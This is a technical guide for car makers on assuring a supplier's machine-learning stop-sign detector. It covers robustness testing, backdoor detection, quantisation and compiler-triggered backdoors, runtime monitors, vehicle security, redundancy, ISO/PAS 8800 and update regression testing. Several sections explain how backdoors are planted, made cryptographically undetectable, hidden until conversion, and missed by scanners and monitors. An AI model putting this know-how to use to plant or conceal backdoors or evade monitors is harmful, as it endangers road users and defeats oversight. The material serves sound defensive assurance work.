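A robustness test gradually worsens a condition until the detector no longer meets its requirement. Hawkins does this with artificial haze, because fog is especially hard for the car's sensors. The chosen model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. A haze level means little to a driver, so the OEM has to convert it to metres of visibility. Hawkins wants the detector to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, which the OEM could check by showing people the same images.

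The OEM should run similar tests with light and shadow. Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment in which researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and the model classified it as 80. Other researchers fooled sign classifiers with shadows. Bright patches and tree shadows also occur without an attacker, so the ordinary test should include them. To check for false detections, the OEM can drive past advertising boards and electronic displays that show pictures of stop signs.

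If the detector fails in dense fog, the Tier-1 can improve it or the companies can agree that the car will not use it in those conditions. If they restrict its use, another component will be required to recognise when the fog is too dense.

### A backdoor the test cannot find

If a yellow sticker makes the detector read stop signs as speed-limit signs, a test without the sticker will not reveal this, whether it includes 3,000 approaches or three million. The calculated failure rate is correct for ordinary roads but does not apply to a junction where somebody has put the sticker on the sign.

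The OEM can test for sticker triggers by pasting thousands of shapes and colours onto recorded images of signs. This takes little effort and would catch some simple backdoors, but it can't cover every trigger. *BadDet+* (2026) describes testing backdoored detectors on a set of traffic-sign images, with blue, green, red, yellow and multicoloured squares as triggers. The colour made little difference to how well the attack worked, so an attacker can pick one that blends in with the sign.

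A trigger may also work only under certain conditions. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on finding backdoors. In some of its test models, a patch worked only on one class of object, only in one position or only in one colour. A tester who put the right sticker in the wrong corner of a sign would see nothing unusual. Other triggers were colour filters over the whole image.

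### What Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, in two settings, even a more thorough tester would miss some backdoors.

In the first case, the tester has query access, which means they can submit inputs and see the outputs but not the weights. A dishonest trainer takes a finished classifier and adds a small calculation that treats one part of the input as a message and another part as its digital signature, then checks whether the signature is valid. An ordinary input contains no valid signature, so the classifier answers as before. Someone with the private key can change the input slightly to include a valid signature, and the added calculation then replaces the classifier's answer.

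The OEM would have to forge a signature to find an input that triggers the backdoor by testing. The proof assumes, like most of modern cryptography, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. The construction works for any classifier. Further training may not remove the backdoor, because the trainer can build the network so that the usual training steps leave its weights unchanged. A tester who has the weights might notice the added calculation, because the construction is not designed to hide it.

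The second result covers testers who have the weights and the training data. The trainer uses the agreed data and training program and tampers only with the random numbers. These numbers look random to any efficient test but contain a secret pattern, and adding that pattern to an input reverses the classifier's answer. Finding the pattern would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible. The proof covers only certain networks with a single hidden layer of random weights, whereas a stop-sign detector has many layers, and training adjusts their weights.

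*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) lists this restriction as a main limit of the work and describes a later extension to arbitrary networks as still impractical. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) add that one version of the 2022 backdoor gives its owner no real advantage, because an outsider can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well.

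One kind of backdoor in deep networks makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output. Even unlimited computing power would hardly help a tester distinguish the tampered model from an untampered one. The backdoor requires a first layer of random weights that training never changes, and limits on how strongly the other layers can stretch or shrink differences between inputs. An OEM can avoid this particular risk by refusing any detector with a fixed random first layer, unless somebody it trusts generated that layer.

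None of these proofs involves a sticker filmed by a moving camera. A valid signature needs fairly exact input values, which changing light and distance would disturb. Goldwasser and colleagues mention that error-correcting codes can make the signature more tolerant, so these disturbances make the attack harder but don't rule it out. An attacker who had broken into the car's computer could alter the image directly.

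The second result implies that an auditor who witnesses a training run should choose the random seed, because the supplier might tamper with the random numbers even if the auditor watches the data and the program. Choosing the seed protects only the numbers drawn during the run, not the purchased weights.

A bribed annotator cannot use cryptography to hide a backdoor in this way. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through its training labels. If 500 labelled images can teach the model which signs carry the trigger, the same number can teach a second model to recognise them. An investigator with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore reconstruct the rule that sets off the backdoor. Kaneko's experiments used language models, but the proof does not depend on the type of network.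 Before an attack, though, the OEM has no examples of signs with the trigger, and the proof doesn't provide a way to get them.

### How well practical detection works

Real attackers may use only a simple sticker as a trigger, and researchers have developed several ways to search for one. TrojAI's most successful method was trigger inversion, which tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model. The program chooses two classes, such as "stop" and "speed limit", and adjusts a small patch until adding it to images of one class makes the model classify them as the other. If a small patch works on most images, the model may have a backdoor.

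ODSCAN, a version for object detectors, classified 94% of 594 models correctly. The research group behind it scored 0.96 and 0.93 in two TrojAI rounds on object detection. The score is the probability that the program rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 0.5.

These results did not hold for other attacks. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, tested ODSCAN on 216 backdoored detectors, and it detected none of them. The triggers affected the whole scene instead of turning one particular class into another, and some had patterns that ODSCAN was not designed to reconstruct.

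Wang and colleagues propose a different check, DistScan. An object detector generates many overlapping boxes and then filters out the duplicates. DistScan measures each class's share of the boxes before filtering and compares it with that class's share of the training data. The two are similar in a clean model, but poisoned training shifts the shares among the boxes, even in images without the trigger. A backdoor that makes the model misclassify stop signs as speed limit signs should therefore make "speed limit" too common among the unfiltered boxes.

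DistScan classified 97% of 288 models correctly on average, without using their weights. But the researchers chose the alarm threshold that worked best on those same models, which an OEM with a single model cannot do. On further attacks and newer detector designs, the average score was 0.87. The images showed everyday objects rather than roads. The method also depends on the Tier-1 giving the true number of examples in each class. An attacker who controls training could try to keep the shares normal.

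*DeBackdoor* (2025) uses a traffic-sign classifier to illustrate its method, which needs little data and searches for one type of trigger at a time. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, reports near-perfect accuracy for this method across several kinds of model and attack. The method can still miss types of trigger that it doesn't search for.

Evidence from driving models is thinner. When Liao and colleagues planted backdoors in lane detectors, they found no detection method made for such models. They did try to remove a backdoor:

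| Treatment of the poisoned lane detector | Attack success | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| 50 more rounds of training on clean data | 63.7% | Not reported |
| Removal of 50 of 512 units in the last convolutional layer | 73.7% | Not reported |
| Removal of 400 of the 512 units | 15.9% | 21.2% |

The only treatment that stopped most attacks also ruined the detector. Reese and colleagues likewise describe complete removal as an unsolved problem.

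An OEM should investigate a warning from a backdoor-detection program before accusing the supplier, because most warnings can be false when backdoors are rare. Suppose one supplied model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and the program catches 97% of backdoored models but also flags 3% of clean ones. Among 1,000 models, it will flag about 31, of which about 30 are clean.

Some false alarms reveal real weaknesses. TrojAI's researchers found that clean models can develop "natural" triggers by learning misleading patterns from their data. If a small sticker makes a clean detector overlook stop signs, the car is in as much danger as if someone had planted the weakness, so the Tier-1 should correct it.

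### What each level of access allows

An interface agreement may give the OEM anything from a test computer to the full training records. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that a tester with the full model can make every check that is possible with queries, and more besides. For the stop-sign detector, the levels compare like this:

| Access | What the OEM can establish | What stays open |
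|---|---|---|
| Queries with its own images | Failure rates on its own roads, weak conditions, reactions to the stickers it tries | A backdoor with any other trigger |
| Also the boxes before filtering, and the class counts | Whether the model favours some classes suspiciously | Backdoors that leave the shares normal; false class counts |
| Also the weights and layout | Whether the layout has unexplained parts, whether trigger inversion finds a patch, how much haze the model provably tolerates | Triggers outside the search; backdoors hidden by cryptography |
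| Also the data and training records | Whether the data contains suspicious images, which batches a flaw affects, whether a repeated run gives similar results | Tampering that reviewers do not recognise; a backdoor in the purchased weights |

Query access is enough to estimate the failure rate, and the weights would not improve the estimate. Most of the items in the later rows help detect deliberate tampering. Training data is especially useful because it may contain the trigger. If someone poisoned the images with yellow stickers, a reviewer can look for them in the dataset instead of guessing every possible sticker.

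Weight analysis, TrojAI's other main method, looks for unusual statistics in a model's weights and works best with a set of comparison models. To be useful, these need to be trained on data from another source. The Tier-1 has many candidates that it trained before choosing one, but if it trained them all on the same poisoned data, they may all have the same backdoor, and none will stand out.

### When the OEM cannot get the access it wants

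The OEM should reject the detector if the Tier-1 will not allow tests on the OEM's own images. Without those tests, the OEM cannot measure the detector's failure rate, and no document can replace that measurement. It also makes sense to reject the detector if its layout contains a part that the Tier-1 cannot explain. The decision is harder when the supplier allows queries but keeps its weights and data secret, because competing suppliers may do the same.

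Restricting the detector's use can make up for weak evidence. If the detector has too few successful test approaches in fog, the car can switch the function off in fog. A speed limit gives the detector more time, because the car from the earlier example needs only about 28 metres to stop at 50 km/h. These restrictions do little against a backdoor, because the sticker also works at low speed in sunshine. If the OEM suspects a backdoor, it has to restrict what the detector controls, for example by letting it show signs on the dashboard but not influence the brakes.

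A digital map in the car can reveal that the detector missed a sign, whatever the cause. A second detector can do the same if its supplier used different data and different starting weights. Otherwise, the same sticker may cause both detectors to miss the sign.

Mathematical safeguards are less promising for road signs. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that adds random noise to the input several times and averages the answers, which cancels small malicious changes. It works only if the noise is larger than the change, and a sticker is a large change, so enough noise to hide the sticker might also hide the sign. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, 2024) presents ways to remove backdoors with query access alone, without first detecting them. Its method for cleaning a whole model assumes that the correct answers closely follow a particular kind of mathematical function, and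 there is no obvious reason to expect this of photographs of stop signs.

An independent assessor can examine what the Tier-1 will not show the OEM. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations have a dedicated team or a certification body test AI models before using them in critical systems. In TrojAI, researchers submitted their detection programs to a server, which ran them on models the researchers could not see. A laboratory could similarly run the OEM's tests on the Tier-1's model on its own computers and give both companies only the results.

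The laboratory needs the weights, the data and the training records, because with only query access it could do little more than the OEM. Its report should list the types of trigger it searched for and how well its tools worked on models with known backdoors. The report can conclude that the laboratory found no backdoor, but no laboratory can support the claim that a model has none.

For a detector connected to the brakes, the OEM should commission the assessment and add a safeguard that does not depend on the model. If the Tier-1 refuses to admit an assessor, the OEM can still use the detector for the dashboard.

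## Fitting the model into the vehicle and arguing that it is safe

After training and before the first customer drives the vehicle, engineers round the stop-sign detector's weights to save memory, convert it to run on the vehicle's chip and feed it images from the production camera. The OEM's acceptance test covers these changes only if the OEM runs it on the finished system and nobody changes that system afterwards.

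### What conversion does to a model

Training programs usually store each weight in 32 bits. Quantisation, a common way to compress a model for a car, reduces this to 8 or even 4. With 8 bits, the weights take up a quarter of the memory. The converter chooses a step size for a group of weights and rounds each weight to the nearest step. If b is the number of bits, then

step = largest weight ÷ (2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1)

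If the largest weight is 1.27, 8-bit quantization has a step of 0.01 and rounds a weight of 0.314 to 0.31. With 4 bits, the step is about 0.18 and the same weight becomes 0.36.

Many converters also round the intermediate results. They set the rounding steps by running sample images, called calibration images, through the model. If the Tier-1 picks only daylight scenes, the steps may work poorly for night scenes.

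How much accuracy compression removes depends on the model. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) compressed a classifier for German road signs to 4 bits, and its accuracy fell only from 96.0% to 95.6%. The accuracy of a similar network for pictures of animals and vehicles fell from 90.8% to 52.7%. Each model therefore needs its own test, even if an earlier one did well.

A compiler then translates the model into instructions for the chip. It merges and reorders calculations to make them faster, for example by replacing (0.1x + 0.3 − 0.1) ÷ √1 with 0.1x + 0.2. The two expressions are mathematically equal, but changing the order of calculations changes the rounding, as it does in training. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared three models before and after compilation, using three compilers and two kinds of processor. The outputs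 always differed, by at most a millionth, but the predicted class stayed the same for all 100 images tested with each model.

The camera and the software that prepares its images can make a bigger difference. A sign's width in pixels is the camera's focal length in pixels times the sign's real width, divided by its distance. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a sign 0.75 metres wide is about 19 pixels wide at 80 metres. If the vehicle's software scales the image to half its width to save time, the sign reaches that size only at 40 metres. The car from the acceptance test needs about 70 metres to stop from 80 km/h, so a detector that needs 19 pixels would find the sign too late.

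### Backdoors that conversion switches on

An attacker can exploit the rounding. With a step of 0.01, weights of 0.306 and 0.314 both become 0.31, so many different originals turn into the same compressed model. The attacker can train a model with a backdoor and then shift its weights until the trigger stops working, while keeping each weight close enough to round to the same value as before. Tests of the original model then miss the backdoor, which works again once the model is compressed.

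*Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) demonstrated a two-step attack of this kind using the standard 8-bit converter of TensorFlow Lite, Google's software for running models on small devices. Accuracy on clean images was about the same before and after conversion, so measuring it did not reveal the backdoor. In *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021), the trigger worked on 9% to 29% of images before compression to 4 bits and on 96% to 100% afterward. The images came from ten classes, so guessing would give about 10%. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) describes such backdoors as a supply-chain threat because the customer activates them by preparing the model for use.

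A compromised conversion tool can also add a backdoor to a clean model. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) describes an attack in which the tool does this by choosing how to round the weights, using the customer's own calibration images.

Chen, Peng and colleagues went further and used unmodified official compilers. They looked for a unit in the model whose value differs very slightly between the original and compiled versions when the trigger is present. They moved the unit's threshold between those two values, so that the trigger leaves the unit off before compilation but switches it on afterwards. Then they trained the later layers to output the attacker's class whenever the unit is on.

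The trigger had no effect on the six original models, and four backdoor detectors rated them about as harmless as clean ones. After compilation, the trigger worked on 97% to 100% of images. On images without the trigger, the original and compiled models agreed at least 99.9% of the time. The attack often weakened when the victim used a different compiler or processor from the one the attacker expected, though in one case it worked fully on all the compilers and processors. The trigger in the main experiments was a square pasted onto small pictures, so the results do not show that a sticker filmed from a moving car would have the same effect.

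Chen, Peng and colleagues also examined 100 popular, unaltered public models. They could construct inputs whose predicted class changed after compilation for 31 of them, starting from images on which the model's two highest class scores were almost tied. A stop-sign detector's scores will sometimes be that close, but usually only for a frame or two, which the tracking software can compensate for.

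### Why the converted model needs its own test

The OEM should treat the converted file as a new model and test it again. Scanning the original for backdoors is still worthwhile, because scanners can miss them in converted models. Pandey and Ye planted an ordinary backdoor in their sign classifier. A trigger-inversion program found it in the original but not in the 8-bit version, where the trigger still worked 99.4% of the time.

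That result comes from one attack on one network design. The 8-bit method they used normally leaves most layers of such a network unrounded, so the rounding probably did not hide the backdoor. More likely, the search failed because it needs gradients and the converted model no longer supplied useful ones. Either way, Pandey and Ye are right to advise scanning before conversion and testing the exact version that goes into the product.

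No single check covers every cause:

| Cause | Scan of the original | OEM repeats the conversion and compares fingerprints | Road images on the vehicle's chip | Sticker search on the vehicle's chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding makes the detector worse | No help | No help | Finds it | Little help |
| Backdoor already active in the original | May find it | No help | No help | May find it |
| Backdoor that sleeps until conversion | No help | No help | No help | May find it |
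| Tampered conversion tool | No help | Finds it if the OEM's copy of the tool is clean | No help | May find it |

To repeat the conversion, the OEM needs the original weights, the calibration images, and the version and settings of each tool. The Tier-1 can add these to the signed training record. If it refuses to hand over the weights, an outside assessor can do the comparison.

The OEM should compare the original and converted detectors approach by approach. Suppose each misses two signs in 3,000 approaches, so their failure rates are equal. If the converted detector misses two different signs, the detectors behave differently on four approaches, and someone should review those recordings.

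The model needs another test whenever the compiler version, chip or camera position changes. Two chips and three camera positions make six combinations to test. The OEM can replay its recordings on both chips, but each camera position needs new recordings. *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, 2026) quotes an industry researcher as saying of such variants that "you cannot test that many". The paper recommends offering fewer variants, which only the OEM's management can decide to do.

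### Safeguards around the detector

Once the tested file is in the car, other parts of the vehicle have to keep it unchanged and limit the harm if it fails.

Secure boot protects the detector's file when the camera's computer starts. A small program in read-only memory checks the digital signature of the next program before running it. That program checks the operating system, which in turn checks the detector. The last check has to include the files stored with the weights, such as the confidence settings. Secure boot does not catch changes that an intruder makes to the detector in working memory while the car is driving.

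Isolation makes it harder for an intruder to get that far. The entertainment system connects to phones and the internet, so it is a likely way in. A gateway, a computer between the car's networks, passes only the messages on a fixed list. It can let the entertainment system read the car's speed but block anything that system sends to the brakes. If entertainment and braking run on one chip, separate virtual machines have to isolate them.

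Message authentication protects data sent from the detector to the planning software, which decides when to brake. The computers running them share a secret key. The sender calculates a short code from the message, a counter and the key. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the codes differ. The counter prevents an attacker from recording a "no sign" message and replaying it later. But an intruder who controls the camera's computer can use its key to send false messages with valid codes.

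Plausibility checks compare the detector's output with another source. Radar may confirm that something stands at the roadside, but it can't identify the sign, so a digital map is more useful. If the map shows a stop sign that the detector has not found, the car can slow down and warn the driver. The decision is harder when the detector finds a stop sign that isn't on the map, because the sign may be new or the detector may be wrong. Gentle braking is a reasonable compromise, since it gives the driver behind more time to react.

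*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* sets numerical limits for such checks in a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads. The car combines satellite positioning, camera and radar to confirm that it is on such a road. If one of them delivers no valid data for 200 milliseconds, the car gives the others more weight. If the combined confidence falls below 0.80, the car must begin to warn the driver and slow down within 100 milliseconds. The values are illustrative, but engineers can test a requirement written in this form.

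### Runtime monitors and fallbacks

A runtime monitor is a separate check that watches the model's inputs or outputs and can trigger a fallback. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) generated one automatically from a written rule and tested it with a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. The rule required the detector to detect a pedestrian less than 30 metres ahead with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. Checking this took less than 0.1% as much computing time as the detector.

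In 100 simulated drives with rain, fog, glare or hidden pedestrians, the detector broke the rule 31 times without any sign that something was wrong. The monitor flagged 29 of these failures. In one, low sun blinded the camera for about a second and a half, and the detector stopped reporting a pedestrian it had been tracking.

In the two drives that the monitor missed, the detector classified the pedestrian with high confidence as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose an extra rule that a real pedestrian must never be labelled "statue". Checking this rule requires knowing which objects are real pedestrians, and that information is available in a simulator but not in a car on the road. A backdoor that turns stop signs into speed-limit signs produces the same kind of confident error, so a monitor that checks only confidence and continuity would probably miss it.

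The stop-sign monitor therefore needs a second source to stand in for the truth. In the notation that Yang and Wang use, a rule based on the map could be

G (map shows a stop sign within 40 m → F[0, 0.5 s] detector confirms it)

G means "always" and F[0, 0.5 s] means "at some point in the next half second". At 50 km/h the car covers 7 metres in that time, which leaves 33 metres, and it needs about 28 to stop.

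A monitor also needs a response to trigger. Yang and Wang distinguish between stopping the vehicle in a controlled way, switching to a backup component, and continuing in a reduced mode, for example by driving more slowly and asking the driver to take over. For a stop-sign detector in a supervised car, slowing down and warning the driver is usually enough. A self-driving car cannot rely on the driver to react in the last few seconds before a junction.

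False alarms limit how drastic the fallback can be. The pedestrian monitor raised none in 100 ordinary drives, but its developers calculate that the true rate could be as high as 3.6% per drive. At that rate, a car that makes 700 trips a year would react needlessly about 25 times. That might be tolerable for a warning light but not for an emergency stop on a busy road.

According to Skoglund and colleagues, a simple monitor can take on all the safety requirements only if it can intervene in every way the model can fail. Some engineers hope for this because they would then need to prove little about the model. Otherwise, the model keeps some of the requirements. A monitor that relies on a map lacking some stop signs does not meet the condition, so the detector still has to be good.

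Engineers can test safeguards by introducing faults on purpose. Skoglund and colleagues froze single bits at 0 or 1 in the inputs to a model that estimates a battery's charge from voltage, current and temperature. Freezing bits at 0 distorted the temperature data most, but the faults in temperature affected the estimate least. An engineer who had looked only at the inputs would have protected the wrong sensor first. For the stop-sign detector, a similar test might freeze the picture or delete every tenth message and record whether the monitor reacts in time.

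### An attack between detector and planner

One of the five ENISA scenarios from Dede and colleagues shows how these safeguards fit together. An intruder in the car's network alters the data that the planning software receives. In the example car, the intruder gets in through the entertainment system and replaces "stop sign, 60 metres ahead" with "no sign". The detector works correctly throughout, so testing it could not have prevented the attack.

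| Safeguard | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | The intruder cannot send messages from the entertainment system to the driving network | An attack through a flaw in the gateway |
| Authenticated messages | The planner discards the forged "no sign" | Messages from a camera computer that the intruder controls |
| Secure boot | Altered software on the camera's computer does not start again after a restart | Changes in working memory during the drive |
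| Map check | The planner expects a sign at this junction and notices that it is missing | Signs that the map lacks, or a map that the intruder has altered too |
| Runtime monitor on the planner's side | A sign that the car was tracking vanishes before the car has passed it | A sign that the intruder suppresses from the first frame |
| Fallback | The car slows down and warns the driver | An intruder who also controls the brakes |

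The monitor has to check the data where the planner receives it. A monitor next to the detector would receive a correct "stop sign" output and report no fault, even if the planner received something different.

The planner also has to treat late or missing messages as a fault, because an intruder who can't forge messages may still be able to flood the network and delay or block real ones. The car would then go into its fallback and slow down. Slowing needlessly is less harmful than missing a stop sign, but an attacker who could cause it in thousands of cars at once would still do damage.

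### When two channels make the same mistake

Redundancy works only if the channels fail at different times. Suppose two detectors each miss one stop sign in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same sign once in a million. Engineers often allow for shared causes with a factor β, the share of each channel's failures that hit both channels together:

chance that both miss ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

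With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the probability that both miss is about one in 10,000. This is about a hundred times higher than if the misses were independent, even though only a tenth of them have a shared cause.

When redundant learned components fail together, the shared cause is often the purchased weights or the training data. If the same labelling firm marked half-hidden stop signs as "yield" in both training sets, both detectors will tend to make that mistake. Running one model on two chips protects against a broken chip but not against errors the model learned.

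A map can also lack the same signs that the detector misses. Some companies build maps from what customers' cars report, and if those cars use the same detector, the map will tend to lack the signs it misses. In the acceptance test's example, a fleet of 100,000 cars could miss 20,000 signs a year. If a map lacked 2% of signs, independently of which ones the detector misses, 400 of these misses would go unnoticed. If it lacked half of the signs the detector misses, 10,000 would go unnoticed, even if the map covered 98% of signs overall. The OEM should therefore ask the map's supplier how it found the stop signs and measure the map's coverage of the signs that the detector missed in tests.

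### ISO/PAS 8800 and the standards next to it

A reviewer will want the tests and safeguards in a recognisable order. According to ISO, ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles from the first requirements to operation, including the evidence for an assurance argument. Its requirements, 49 by Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld's count, are in clauses 7 to 15:

| Clause | Subject | For the stop-sign detector |
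|---|---|---|
| 7 | Safety management | OEM and Tier-1 plan the work and name who does it |
| 8 | Assurance argument | They collect reasons and evidence from the start and evaluate the argument before release |
| 9 | Safety requirements | "Stop at stop signs" becomes limits on misses, false detections and position errors |
| 10 | Choice of technology and architecture | The Tier-1 chooses the type of model, and the companies plan measures such as a monitor |
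| 11 | Data | The Tier-1 specifies, collects and checks the images and labels |
| 12 | Verification and validation | The Tier-1 tests the model, and the OEM tests it as part of the car |
| 13 | Safety analysis | Both look for causes of errors and ways to prevent them |
| 14 | Operation | The OEM watches the detector in use and responds to new risks |
| 15 | Confidence in tools | The Tier-1 shows why it trusts the training software, the converter and the compiler |

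Developers can repeat these steps. If a test in fog leads the companies to restrict the function's use, both the requirement and the safety argument change.

ISO 26262 still applies to everything in the function except the model and the AI system around it. Skoglund and colleagues also divide the AI system itself, applying ISO 26262 to the ordinary program that evens out the light in an image before it reaches the detector, and ISO/PAS 8800 to the detector. ISO 21448 also applies because the function depends on a camera.

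A detector with a low rating under ISO 26262 can still need assessment under ISO 21448. ISO 26262 combines the severity of an accident with how often the situation arises and how well people can control it. For the hands-off function, engineers at Qualcomm rated a collision as severe but the situation as rare and normally controllable. The result was "quality management", the category without special safety requirements. ISO 21448 calls for further assessment whenever harm is possible and control is not assured, however rare the situation. A stop-sign detector in a supervised car could easily receive the same low rating and still need this further assessment.

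### An assurance case from several companies' evidence

An assurance case, or safety case, is an argument that breaks a top-level claim into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) uses a newer form that adds "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false. The developers must answer each defeater or openly accept the remaining risk, which makes it harder to collect only favourable evidence.

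A short safety case for the detector could start from the claim that the car stops at stop signs or warns the driver in time, within the agreed failure limit, on the roads and in the weather for which the OEM has released the function.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Owner of the evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector's limits follow from the car's | Calculation of permitted misses | OEM | Customers meet more stop signs than it assumes |
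| The data cover the conditions, and the labels are right | Dataset requirements, second labelling, decisions on disagreements | Tier-1 and labelling firms | Both firms followed the same wrong instruction |
| Nobody tampered with the training run | Signed record, access logs, auditor's report on the data centre | Tier-1 and cloud provider | An administrator signed a false record |
| The purchased weights contain no backdoor (weakest link) | Scan of the original, sticker search on the converted model | Tier-1 and OEM | The trigger was not among those they tried, and the seller has no training record |
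| The converted detector misses fewer than 0.1% of signs | 3,000 approaches without a failure on the vehicle's chip | OEM | The test roads differ from customers' roads |
| Nobody can alter the detector or its messages in the car | Results of secure-boot and intrusion tests | OEM and Tier-1 | An intruder controls the camera's computer |
| The car notices most of the remaining misses | Map coverage on missed signs, fault-injection results | OEM and map supplier | The map has the same gaps as the detector |

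The claim about the purchased weights is the weakest because more testing can hardly strengthen it. The Tier-1 could train from its own weights, which takes computing time, or find a seller with a signed training record. Otherwise, the top claim should not depend on this row. The companies can accept that a backdoor may exist and argue that the car would still notice a missed sign. The top claim then depends much more on the last row, and a version of the car without a map has no safety case.

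All the evidence has to concern the same model. A scan of version 3.1 is weak evidence about version 3.2, as is a test before conversion about the converted file. If each document includes the model's fingerprint, a reviewer can check this in minutes, though gathering the documents may take longer. One functional safety specialist told Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld that evidence "is spread across different places" and that people collect it by hand.

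LHPES's *ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262*, a guide from an engineering consultancy, recommends one safety case with a branch for each of ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800. This avoids three separate arguments that nobody compares. But the outline has no branch for cybersecurity, so the rows on tampering, backdoors and intruders have no obvious place in it. An OEM that uses the outline should add one for ISO/SAE 21434.

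### How far companies apply the specification

Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld wrote their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in partnership with IBM. They interviewed 12 people, including safety engineers, researchers and business developers, and later interviewed six more. Some interviewees knew ISO/PAS 8800, but their organisations largely lacked formal procedures for conforming to it. This is partly because no law requires conformity and partly because a company would have to redo some of the work when the specification changes.

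Few people had practical experience with the specification, so the study often relies on what they said about ISO 26262. Even for that standard, practice may differ from conformity on paper. An industry researcher said of one requirement, "Nobody does that, even though everybody claims here, we are ISO 26262 compliant." Others described teams that program first and analyse the hazards afterwards.

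The finding on adoption rests mainly on the first 12 interviews, with eight people working in Sweden, three in Germany and one in Japan. The six later interviewees, half of whom also worked in Sweden, mainly assessed the authors' diagrams of where AI tools could help with the work. The authors did not inspect any company's documents. However, they chose many of the participants for their knowledge of safety standards, so awareness across the industry may well be lower than in their sample.

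LHPES, by contrast, claims that OEMs are asking Tier-1 suppliers of camera and sensor software for the 2026 and 2027 model years to attest that their development process is in line with ISO/PAS 8800, and that this is "becoming a gate" for suppliers. It also says that approval authorities have begun to ask for such evidence. The firm sells help with this work and names no OEM, contract or authority, so its claims are weaker evidence than the interviews, which are themselves limited.

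Both accounts could be true. A purchasing department can add a question about ISO/PAS 8800 to its form, and a supplier can answer yes because two of its engineers have read the document. An OEM that wants stronger evidence should ask the Tier-1 to show how it met each of the 49 requirements, or why one does not apply, then request the documents supporting a few of its answers. For the stop-sign detector, clause 15 is a good place to start, because the Tier-1 should be able to name the converter and compiler it used and show how it checked them.

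## Releasing a changed model over the air

Version 3.2 of the stop-sign detector is in 500,000 cars when the Tier-1 discovers that some annotators labelled stop signs half hidden by branches as "yield". It corrects the labels, retrains the model and offers the OEM version 3.3. The program around the model has not changed, and the new model file has the same layout as the old one but contains different numbers.

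### Better on average, worse on faded signs

Version 3.3 has to pass the OEM's acceptance test like any other model. It also needs a regression test, which looks for things the old version could do and the new one cannot. The OEM replays the same recordings through both versions on the vehicle's chip and compares the results approach by approach. On its set of difficult approaches, the (invented) results are:

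| Condition | Approaches | 3.2 misses | 3.3 misses | Newly found | Newly missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half hidden by branches | 1,000 | 7 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Low sun | 1,000 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Faded sign | 1,000 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 3,000 | 12 | 8 | 9 | 5 |

Version 3.3 misses a third fewer signs than version 3.2, but it misses five that 3.2 found, four of them faded. The update therefore makes the car worse for a driver who passes such a sign every day. A manager who sees only the total number of misses would probably approve the release.

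The total is also weaker evidence than it looks, because only the 14 approaches on which the versions disagree can show which is better. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be a coin toss, and 3.3 would do better on at least nine of the 14 about 21% of the time. The result for faded signs is just as uncertain, since a given version would do worse on at least four of the five disagreements 19% of the time. The OEM therefore needs more recordings of faded signs before it decides. If these produce 12 newly missed signs and three newly found ones, the Tier-1 has to revisit its data, because equally good versions would produce a result at least that bad less than 2% of the time.

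An OEM that compares 20 conditions will usually find one that looks worse by chance, so it should choose in advance the conditions in which it will accept no deterioration. An engineer should also watch the recording of every newly missed sign, because a miss on a plain, well-lit stop sign is a reason to stop the release regardless of the statistics.

Other software may depend on how the old model scores its detections. Suppose a runtime monitor raises an alarm when confidence falls below 0.8, and version 3.3 finds the same signs as 3.2 but reports 0.75 where 3.2 reported 0.85. The monitor will now raise false alarms, even though the detector is no worse. The regression test therefore has to include the tracking software and the monitor.

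A changed model also needs new security tests. Dede and colleagues recommend assessing the security and robustness of every model update, because an update can add weaknesses that attackers could exploit. Finding no backdoors in version 3.2 is little evidence that version 3.3 has none.

### UN Regulation 156 and ISO 24089

UN Regulation 156, the companion to the cybersecurity regulation, has the same two stages. Under its original text (UN, 2021), the OEM first needs a certificate for its software update management system, meaning the processes by which it prepares, checks and records updates. It then needs an approval for each vehicle type. If the certificate later expires, existing approvals stay valid.

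In the EU, the regulation has covered all new vehicle types since July 2024, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency. Since July 2026 it has also covered every new complete vehicle whose manufacturer sends updates after registration that affect approved characteristics.

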